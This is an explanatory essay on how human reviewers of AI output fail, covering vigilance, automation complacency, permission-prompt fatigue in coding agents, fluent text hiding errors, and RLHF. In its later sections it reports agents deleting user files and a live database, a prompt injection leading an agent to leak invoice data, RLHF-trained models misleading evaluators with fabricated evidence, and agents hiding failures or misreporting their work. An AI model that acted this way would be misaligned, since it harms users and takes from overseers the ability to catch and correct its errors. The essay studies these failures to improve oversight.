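A reviewer could in principle reverse a change of criterion, for example after learning that misses have serious consequences, but mind-wandering is a different problem. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, point out that the two are hard to tell apart with the usual measurements. Someone who stops attending for a while reports no targets and raises no false alarms, which looks much like a combination of greater caution and reduced ability to detect targets.

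Lapses of attention can look like a weaker ability to spot errors and a greater reluctance to flag them. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and a criterion of zero, but approves one output in five without taking in any of it. The detection rate falls from 84% to 67%, and the share of sound outputs flagged falls from 16% to 13%. From those rates, the standard formulas give a d′ of about 1.6 and a criterion of about 0.35. An analyst might then recommend training and a reminder of the harm mistakes can do, even though the reviewer's knowledge and standards haven't changed.

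Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why people miss more signals as a long watch goes on. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that people become more cautious about reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague reported that they become less able to detect one. According to Klein and Feltmate, later work leaned towards caution as the explanation, with a possible loss of ability when events come fast, though researchers have recently questioned even that loss. Hemmerich and colleagues cite newer studies in which caution and lapses of attention both reliably predicted the increase in missed signals, but loss of sensitivity did not.

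Lapses may also explain much of the prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials and recorded how often their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. If they are right, signal detection theory describes the pattern of errors well but gives the wrong reason for many of them. One experiment at 10% prevalence cannot settle the matter, and mind wandering and the cause that signal detection theory proposes could easily both affect the same reviewer on the same afternoon.

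### When the machine usually gets it right

Neither Mackworth's participants nor the volunteers who searched for tools had a machine to rely on. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied people who did. Their participants used a simple flight simulation, keeping a moving target centred and managing the fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected most of the faults. Participants had to catch the faults it missed.

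For some participants, the system corrected a constant share of the faults, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system caught roughly a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for people whose system kept changing. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very well whether or not the system's reliability changed.

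This last result is the most useful for designing a review job. The participants had no trouble seeing the failures when they looked, but with two other tasks to do, they no longer looked often enough.

This competition for attention is central to the model that Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They argue that a person with several tasks gives less attention to an automated task that seems to run well without help, and uses the rest for the manual tasks. If nothing goes wrong, the person sees no reason to change. In automation bias, a reviewer may open all the evidence but still give it too little attention once the system's suggestion is on the screen.

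Skill offers only limited protection against complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss a study in which pilots with about 440 hours of flying experience caught more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups were complacent. In another study they discuss, experienced air traffic controllers had a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft. When it failed, far fewer of them noticed the conflict than when they had worked without it. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects both beginners and experts and that simple practice does not remove it.

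Training that includes failures is more promising. In an experiment published in 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people a simulated process plant and an automatic aid for diagnosing its faults. Participants who had seen the aid make a wrong diagnosis during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but still not completely.

### When it makes sense not to look

In "Attention and Complacency" (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that researchers were too quick to blame the operator, because missing a failure does not prove complacency. A person with several instruments to watch can't look at all of them at once, and the best schedule checks an instrument less often if it rarely needs checking. Even someone who follows that schedule perfectly will sometimes miss a failure. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person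 should have looked and then show that they looked less often.

The objection is a good one, because missed failures alone don't show that people monitored too little. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring the tendency, defines complacency partly as monitoring less than some proper rate. But it also notes that researchers have often measured complacency only by counting missed or late detections. The 1993 experiment has this weakness, since it shows that constant reliability led to more misses but not that the participants divided their attention badly.

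For a reviewer, one can estimate the proper rate by comparing what a check costs with the loss it can be expected to prevent. Ignoring false alarms, checking an output pays if

chance of a fault × detection rate × loss from a fault > cost of the check

Checking less as a system improves can be sensible. Suppose a reviewer costs €40 an hour, spends three minutes on each check, and catches 80% of the faults in what they read. Each check then costs €2. If 1% of outputs are faulty, checking is worth the money only if a missed fault costs more than €250. If the agents improve until one output in a thousand is faulty, that threshold rises to €2,500.

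But the average hides a large difference between routine and unusual outputs. In the earlier example, 9,000 routine outputs contained 45 faults, and 1,000 unusual ones contained 55. If a fault costs €300 on average, spending €2 to check a routine output prevents an expected loss of €1.20, while spending the same amount on an unusual one prevents €13.20. A reviewer who skips all the routine outputs is therefore making the right choice, even though 45 faults a day get through, but one who skims the unusual outputs is complacent, even if no faults happen to get through that day.

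This test is hard to apply honestly. The reviewer saves three minutes while a customer or the company bears the loss, so skipping the check can make sense for the reviewer but leave everyone else worse off. A very large potential loss can also justify checking even when faults are rare. At a fault rate of one in a thousand, checking a €100,000 payment that might go to the wrong account prevents an expected loss of €80, which is still 40 times the cost of the check. The calculation also depends on the current fault rate, which a reviewer who has stopped looking is unlikely to know.

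There is also evidence that people check too little by any reasonable standard. Bahner and colleagues met Moray and Inagaki's demand by comparing the readings participants opened with those needed to verify each diagnosis. Participants opened too few, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes another experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, as a sensible observer would. Yet even with quite unreliable automation, they did worse than people doing the job by hand. Rational neglect explains why people caught more failures with less reliable automation better than it explains why they still did worse than people working by hand.

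### Long runs of correct AI output

If reviewers adjust to what they see, a long run of correct AI answers should make them less likely to catch the next wrong one. The evidence from recent experiments is somewhat indirect.

A 2025 experiment, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, varied the reliability of an automated aid between blocks of trials and gave participants immediate feedback on their performance. Their accuracy rose and fell with the aid's, most strongly when the aid was getting worse. Their trust did not follow these changes but depended on how reliable the aid had been at the start, and it declined in both groups. So even with immediate feedback, people did not fully make up for worse advice. But accuracy was measured across all answers, so it would fall as the advice got worse even if participants caught the same share of the aid's errors. The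 experiment also did not isolate how well people catch the first error after a long run of correct advice.

The 2026 study of mind wandering is also complete, but its participants searched without an AI system. An older experiment, *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018), tested whether people's minds wander more when the machine they supervise is more reliable. The researchers expected this, reasoning that reliability makes people complacent, but they didn't find it. They had only 16 participants, all volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, so the result is weak evidence against the idea. It is consistent with the possibility that supervising any machine may be boring, however reliable the machine is.

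Another 2026 study, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tests a remedy related to planted errors, which are known faults that an organisation inserts to see whether reviewers catch them. The paper describes the prevalence effect as stubborn, which fits the many kinds of professionals who have shown it.

The experiment closest to this question was still only a proposal in May 2026. Its designers plan to have 200 people check an AI system's verdicts on simulated phishing emails, to test whether streaks of correct verdicts make people worse at noticing a wrong one. They expect that it will. Longer streaks also make errors rarer, so the designers would need to keep the overall error rate the same for everyone. Otherwise, a drop in detection could come from the prevalence effect alone, without any change in people's trust in the AI.

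## What happens when people approve an agent's actions one by one

Every working day, programmers who use coding agents approve long runs of harmless requests to do things like run a command. This can produce approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people refuse when one of the requests is dangerous, and data on how customers handle real requests.

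### What the programmer sees

A typical Claude Code approval prompt, shown in Anthropic's documentation, has the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands), a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command itself, "npm test". The programmer can answer no, yes, or yes with an instruction not to ask again about commands that start the same way. That instruction also applies to later sessions on the same project. Claude Code normally reads and searches the project's files without asking, so most prompts concern actions that could change something or reach outside the project.

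How often an agent asks for approval depends on its settings. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as an illustration. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what a program can touch. For the other 720, or about one in 14, the agent would have stopped to ask a person. A programmer complained to Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

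Reading a command doesn't always reveal its effect. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file setup.py contains. Similarly, "cargo build" assembles a program from its parts, and if one of those parts comes from an attacker, it can read the key the programmer uses to log in to other computers. The approval prompt looks the same whether or not the code is malicious. In one of their cases, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

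Sometimes an earlier step makes a harmless-looking action dangerous. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, imagine a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so even an alert reviewer would probably approve unless they remembered how the agent had made the file.

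### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's experiment used a much easier case. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

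Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also tested the same commands on the automatic classifier that can now approve or block actions for the user. It blocked 89% of them, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

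With so many testers, chance alone could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The result is harder to apply to everyday work, because the testers had no projects of their own to lose. Moray and Inagaki count a check as worthwhile only if it prevents enough loss, and by that standard approving a destructive command in a throwaway environment could even be sensible. A programmer who could lose a week of work has more reason to read the command first. But the commands were blatant and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made refusals more likely. The missing stakes seem the more serious problem, so careful programmers probably do better than 13.6% on their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems, which would make little sense if careful review caught only one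 danger in seven.

The decline from 17% to 5% is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people and can't show whether any one person's attention faded. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the command's position, or how many testers had answered 50 prompts before seeing it. Some of the drop could come from differences between testers, since those who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest or whose tasks produce the most routine requests.

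But even the early figure of 17% is low. About 83% of the testers who saw the command early in the session approved it, before many prompts could have worn them down. They may have formed the habit of approving prompts in earlier work, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment. Fatigue during the session can explain at most the difference between 17% and 5%.

It would also help to know how many harmless commands the testers refused. If they refused 3% of them, as real users do, signal detection theory would put their sensitivity, d′, at only about 0.8, meaning that professional testers could barely tell a clearly dangerous command from a routine one. More plausibly, most of them didn't read the prompt properly. If each tester who did had a 90% chance of refusing, then only about 15% of the testers read it properly.

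### The closest thing to a replication

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. In three other studies from 2026, people approved or refused an agent's actions, but a far larger share of the requests were bad than in this experiment.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Alex Wauters made a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, and analysed 409,000 of their decisions in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026). Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them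 unsafe.

| Study | Bad requests | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 14% |
| Wauters | About 34% | About 66% |
| Yan, people approving every action | 39% | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% |

When bad requests were common, people refused three to five times as large a share of them. This fits the prevalence effect but doesn't demonstrate it, because the participants, the requests and the time pressure also differed. Some of Yan's bad requests also weren't very bad. Of the 34 people who reviewed each action, 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome.

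Players of the game missed only about 12% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on a disk, while Anthropic's testers missed 86% of commands that were also clearly dangerous. The players were looking for threats because that was the point of the game. People can evidently recognise such commands when they expect them, which is another reason to think the testers weren't reading the commands. Even so, 7% of players approved every prompt.

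Showing people fewer prompts does not necessarily make them read more carefully. Yan had another group write rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be set to "allow", "ask" or "never", and people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action one by one. The two percentages don't cover quite the same requests, because "never" rules had already blocked some.

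### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, put the rate at 93%. Users may have become less careful since then, but a change in which actions trigger a prompt could also have raised the rate.

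A high approval rate, like a low override rate, is poor evidence of carelessness, because even careful reviewers approve most requests when most are harmless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. The automatic reviewer at OpenAI that Trębacz and colleagues describe examines every request it receives and still approves about 99% of them. The planted command is much stronger evidence because the right answer was known.

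Users differ in how closely they say they read permission requests. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. More than three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. That is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but someone who approves by default won't notice when a request is one of these. Care in one kind of review may also not carry over to another. In a survey of 203 users of coding agents, described in CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved some kinds of action without close review.

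The settings files are more revealing because they record users' decisions to stop being asked. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing some Bash commands without a prompt, and that share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% of users have rules that allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules that allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python. It isn't entirely clear whether those are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. A rule for Python lets the agent write and run a program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere, so it is broader than it sounds. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had made the same rule.

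Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which skips the approval prompts, and that 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command. The second figure includes users who sensibly stopped approving a repeated command, such as a test suite, along with those who took the more serious step of skipping every prompt. Some bypass sessions are harmless too, because the documentation recommends the mode only for isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage.

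These settings lower coverage, the share of actions that people see, while approval fatigue lowers the detection rate among the actions they do see. Suppose dangerous commands are spread evenly over sessions, a quarter of sessions have no prompts, and users catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands in the other sessions. Users would then stop about 10% of all dangerous commands, and fewer if allow-rules let more of them through.

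### When agents damaged real files

Reports from users show what can happen after people stop checking. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated between February 2024 and March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Harm had occurred in 158 of them, and the rest demonstrated an attack or described a weakness. Among the cases where it was known whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss.

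Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, an approval prompt appeared but didn't show what the command would do to the files. A few reports involved both problems. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

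The damage came more often from people turning prompts off than from misreading them. Zhong and colleagues think people turned them off out of fatigue, since the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. That is plausible, but a bug report is better evidence that someone disabled the prompts than of why they did. The collected reports also can't show how often review fails, because people rarely report dangerous commands they refused.

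Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for riskier work, so the gap can't be attributed to the approval method alone.

Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about the security of AI agents, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that confirmation fatigue is real and that constant requests to click "OK" won't produce safe behaviour. He also points out that the classifier let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download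 model files before running the tests. The download command looks routine, but the program it fetches steals data. Willison would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm.

An attacker could also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. An attacker who can make an agent send 50 trivial requests before a harmful one would have a good chance of getting the harmful one approved.

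### Actions, plans and finished work

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, according to Anthropic. This suggests that the same people who approve commands with little thought will consider a different kind of request more carefully.

A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it describes the work in ordinary language, which the user can compare with what they wanted. The user also reviews a plan once per task instead of approving commands every few seconds. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that prompts for single commands, which dominate current products, give the reviewer the least information, while plans and previews of file changes give the most.

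But the two rejection rates measure different things. Someone who rejects a plan may only want a different database or a shorter report, and expects a revised plan. Rejecting "npm test" gains the user very little. Plans probably also deserve rejection more often, since a plan can be unsuitable in more ways than a test command can be dangerous. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. At present, an agent denied permission to delete a file with one command can try another command with the same effect.

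The gap is good evidence that people read plans and have opinions about them, but it doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous plan. Nobody has tested that by planting one. Rejection rates also vary between products. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a deployment of another coding system, HULA, in which engineers approved 82% of the plans, and warns that approval alone doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed them. A plan also can't show what the agent will do if it later reads a malicious web page or mistypes a file name.

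People also miss defects when they check only at the end. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers finished code from an agent. Some of it contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch, and participants were told that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In about four-fifths of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent nearly 11 minutes on average on the tasks where they fixed the defect and under six on the others. The 39% rate is better than 13.6%, but the task was different, and checking finished work is too late if the agent has already deleted something.

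Checks in the middle of a task may be a reasonable compromise. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people worked with an agent that asked for confirmation at intermediate points. They finished about 14% sooner than when they confirmed only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. But we can infer little from the time saved about whether they caught more dangerous actions.

Another possibility is to keep the question about a single action but give the reviewer more to go on. Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt, with 20 people using each:

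| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The last version would tell the reviewer in the auditor example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Between the first version and the last, people got better at telling the requests apart (sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.8) and more willing to object (the criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.2). Most of the improvement came from the added facts. It is uncertain whether organising them helped further, since the adjusted difference from the full log could plausibly be zero.

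Better prompts take about twice as long to answer. Suppose each of the 10,000 daily outputs in the running example takes an agent ten actions, and 7.2% of the actions need approval, as in OpenAI's illustration. The five reviewers would get 7,200 prompts a day. If they spent all 30 hours of their combined reading time on prompts, they would have 15 seconds for each. The volunteers took slightly longer than that with the short description, and they approved more than half of the unsafe requests. With the better prompts, at 33 seconds each, the organisation would need more than twice as many reviewers, and none of them would have time to read a finished letter or invoice.

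## How fluent writing hides errors

Reviewers can read a whole letter and still miss an error because the letter reads well. Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency", and people tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that people rated statements as truer when they had seen them before. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people simple claims about which country a town is in, and people judged more of the claims true when the colour of the print stood out clearly from the background.

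Judging writing by how easy it is to read works when ease goes along with the quality the reader cares about, and clear writing used to be a rough sign of competence.

### Why good prose was once a useful clue

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an action can reveal ability if it is harder for people who lack that ability. A clear letter about a complicated contract used to be evidence that its writer understood the contract, because someone who didn't would have struggled to write it.

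In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured the value of such a clue on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off coding jobs. They scored how closely each application addressed the job. Before language models became common, a score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as a bid $26 lower, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had reason to care about the score because it reflected effort and predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Once applicants could use language models, employers gave much less weight to tailoring, and the score stopped predicting success. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, workers tended to have spent less effort on the better-tailored ones.

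Scientific papers show a similar change, but the clue is complex writing. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review). Recent papers with longer words and sentences were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they did. The detection of AI help was imperfect, and this isn't evidence about fluency, because long words make text harder to read. But it suggests that reviewers can lose several familiar signs of careful work at once.

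Suppose clerks wrote the organisation's letters, 5% of the letters were faulty, and 80% of the faulty letters were badly written, compared with 20% of the sound ones. A reviewer who read only the badly written letters would read 23% of the total and see 80% of the faulty ones. If an agent wrote every letter equally well, the reviewer couldn't use the quality of the writing to choose which letters to read. Reading 23% of them would then reveal, on average, only 23% of the faulty ones.

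### Can readers tell an invented passage from a true one?

In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues asked 81 people without expert knowledge to rate short summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were true. The researchers had invented others of the same length and tone, including a history of silk under an emperor of the nonexistent "Hua Dynasty". Each participant read one unmarked summary, one labeled as AI-generated, and one beside a panel showing how many of its claims had support.

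Without any marking, participants rated invented summaries 6.28 on average and true ones 5.78, a difference small enough to be chance. One participant called the passages "believable and well written". With the panel, true summaries averaged 8.08 and invented ones 3.93, but the researchers had set the panel to be right every time.

The result for unmarked text is weaker than it looks. Every summary was fluent, so the experiment can't show whether clumsily written inventions would have fooled fewer people. The unmarked true summaries were also all about quantum computing, while the unmarked inventions were about silk or matcha. If the quantum topic alone lowered believability ratings by about one point, participants could have rated true text about 0.6 points above invented text on the same topic and still produced these averages. A topic effect of that size would also fit the ratings of the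 labelled summaries. Even then, a gap of 0.6 points on a ten-point scale would be of little use to someone deciding which letters to send.

Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, studied people improving someone else's draft, which is closer to office work. They gave 297 people with backgrounds in computer science abstracts of published papers to edit. Some were the originals, and GPT-4o had written the others. Participants could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted an edited abstract. When they didn't know who had written the draft, they changed about 245 characters in the AI-written abstracts and 310 in the human-written ones.

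Participants also rated the AI-written abstracts more readable than the originals (an average of 73 out of 100, compared with 68) and felt more confident about their edits to them. Readability accounted for nearly half of that difference in confidence. People edited less when they found an abstract readable, but Hazra and colleagues didn't show that this explains why they edited AI-written drafts less than human-written ones.

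Reviewers accepted 71% of the edited AI drafts and 73% of the edited human ones, which is no reliable difference, so the lighter editing of the AI drafts was not obviously a mistake. The experiment therefore shows when people think a text is finished, not how many errors they missed. Contrary to the overall trend, participants with doctorates changed the AI-written abstracts more than the human ones, so experience may help people look past fluent writing.

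### Citations, confidence and explanations

Readers also rely on other signs of care that AI can now produce easily. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as evidence of accuracy. In "Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses" (2025), Yifan Ding and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they included citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. A reviewer who sees a contract clause cited in a letter may assume that someone has already looked it up.

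A confident tone can also hide errors. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo reported in "Human feedback is not gold standard" (2023) that people perceived fewer factual errors in more assertive answers. Reviewers need reasons to check a decision, but Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation helps only if reviewers can test it against something else, such as the customer's file or a verdict they reached before seeing the AI's answer.

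An AI system may write just as fluently about subjects it handles badly as about those it handles well. In *Between Knowledge and Care* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026), seven physicians scored four AI systems' answers to questions about type 2 diabetes. The systems did well on facts and lifestyle advice but poorly on reasoning about medication. Chen and colleagues use the term "fluency illusion" for polished language that gives such answers more authority than their content deserves. The study is small, but it illustrates the danger that a reviewer who has read ten good answers about diet will too readily trust an equally fluent one about insulin.

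### What happened when a model learned from approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This could teach the model to give better answers, or answers that look better to the people judging them.

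*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested which of these happened. The researchers trained small models, with about seven billion parameters each, on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In the programming task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests.

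| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted judgements of readers who had assessed arguments about the passages | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks, yet evaluators approved their answers more often. The share of faulty programs that evaluators caught fell from about 70% to 52%. They spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model, so laziness doesn't explain the drop. With a similar drop, the organisation's reviewers would catch about three faults a day instead of about four.

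In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly, for example with statistics that seemed relevant. The original's errors were sometimes easy to spot because it argued for one answer and concluded with the other. In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while the original's typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so readability can't explain why evaluators accepted them. A system that learns from approval may exploit whatever weakness its reviewers have, and trust in fluent writing is only one possibility.

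Later work has cast doubt on how far the result applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original study's code and found that it had cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens during training. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage.

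They repeated one of the two reading set-ups with the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed low, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, though perhaps not all of the original pattern. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. According to ICLR Blogposts, the original team defended the cuts as realistic because human evaluators also work with limited information.

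Evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, and that measurement still holds, but the claim that standard training produces such models is now much weaker. A reviewer who judges a letter without seeing the contract is in much the same position as that reward model.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of deception and flattery in AI models use ambiguous concepts and experimental designs too weak to guide safety decisions.

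### From tired reviewers to smoother output

Mitchell and colleagues describe a "potential" feedback loop that could make reviewing harder over time:

1. Reviewers who are tired or out of touch with the work approve output that reads well.
2. Developers take the approvals as evidence of good work and train the system on them.
3. The system produces more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim.
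4. Reviewers see less reason to look closely, and approve still more.

Nobody has to intend any of this. The trouble comes from training on approval when the real goal is correct work. If p is the share of outputs that are faulty, H the detection rate and F the share of sound outputs that reviewers flag, then

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)

Removing every fault would raise the approval rate by p(H − F). Making every fault undetectable instead would raise it by pH, which is slightly more. In the running example, with a 1% fault rate (p), a 70% detection rate (H) and a 5% false alarm rate (F), the gains are 0.65 and 0.70 percentage points. Approval alone therefore does not favor fixing faults over hiding them.

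Writing sound outputs so that reviewers never flag them would raise approval by almost five points, more than seven times the gain from removing every fault. This would spare reviewers false alarms, but a style that reassures them about sound outputs will probably reassure them about faulty ones too. Fatigue further weakens the incentive to remove faults. If the detection rate falls to 35% and false alarms stay the same, the gain from removing every fault drops to 0.30 points. It reaches zero when reviewers flag sound and faulty outputs equally often.

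The evidence for the loop is uneven:

| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Reviewers miss more when their attention falls | Many experiments, mostly with images and signals |
| Reviewers accept errors more readily in text that reads well | A few experiments, most of them indirect |
| Developers train on people's approval | Common for ratings of chatbot answers, but less clear for approvals of agents' actions |
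| Training on approval makes errors harder to catch | Wen and colleagues' experiment, with its disputed set-up |
| Smoother output makes reviewers less careful, and the loop repeats | Conjecture |

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it excessively flattering. The company later wrote that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed. Approval had apparently helped push a widely used model in a direction its developer didn't want. The parallel with reviewers approving polished text is only partial, because this case involved flattery and the ratings came from ordinary users rather than tired reviewers.

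Developers can weaken the loop by training on something other than approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers, it became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. Rewarding correctness is easiest for work such as code, where thorough tests can show whether the result is right, and much harder for a letter to an unhappy customer.

### When an agent reports on its own work

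An agent often finishes a task with a short summary of what it did. A reviewer who reads only the summary is auditing the agent's account of the work, not the work itself. The summary may be clear and consistent because the agent left out whatever went wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that couldn't complete a task hid the failure, for example by substituting another source for one they couldn't open or by fabricating a file. They also cite evidence that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what led to its actions. Yet experienced programmers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

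An agent's account can mislead someone even after they have discovered the damage. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database and then told him he couldn't restore it. He tried anyway and recovered the data.

Summaries do save a great deal of time. Suppose that a reviewer can check one in 30 seconds instead of spending three minutes on the full output. The organisation's five reviewers could then cover 3,600 outputs a day instead of 600. If half of all faults are visible in the summaries and the reviewers catch 70% of those, they will find

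100 × 0.36 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 12.6 faults a day

That is three times the 4.2 they would expect from reading full outputs. By this count, summaries remain the better choice as long as they reveal more than one fault in six.

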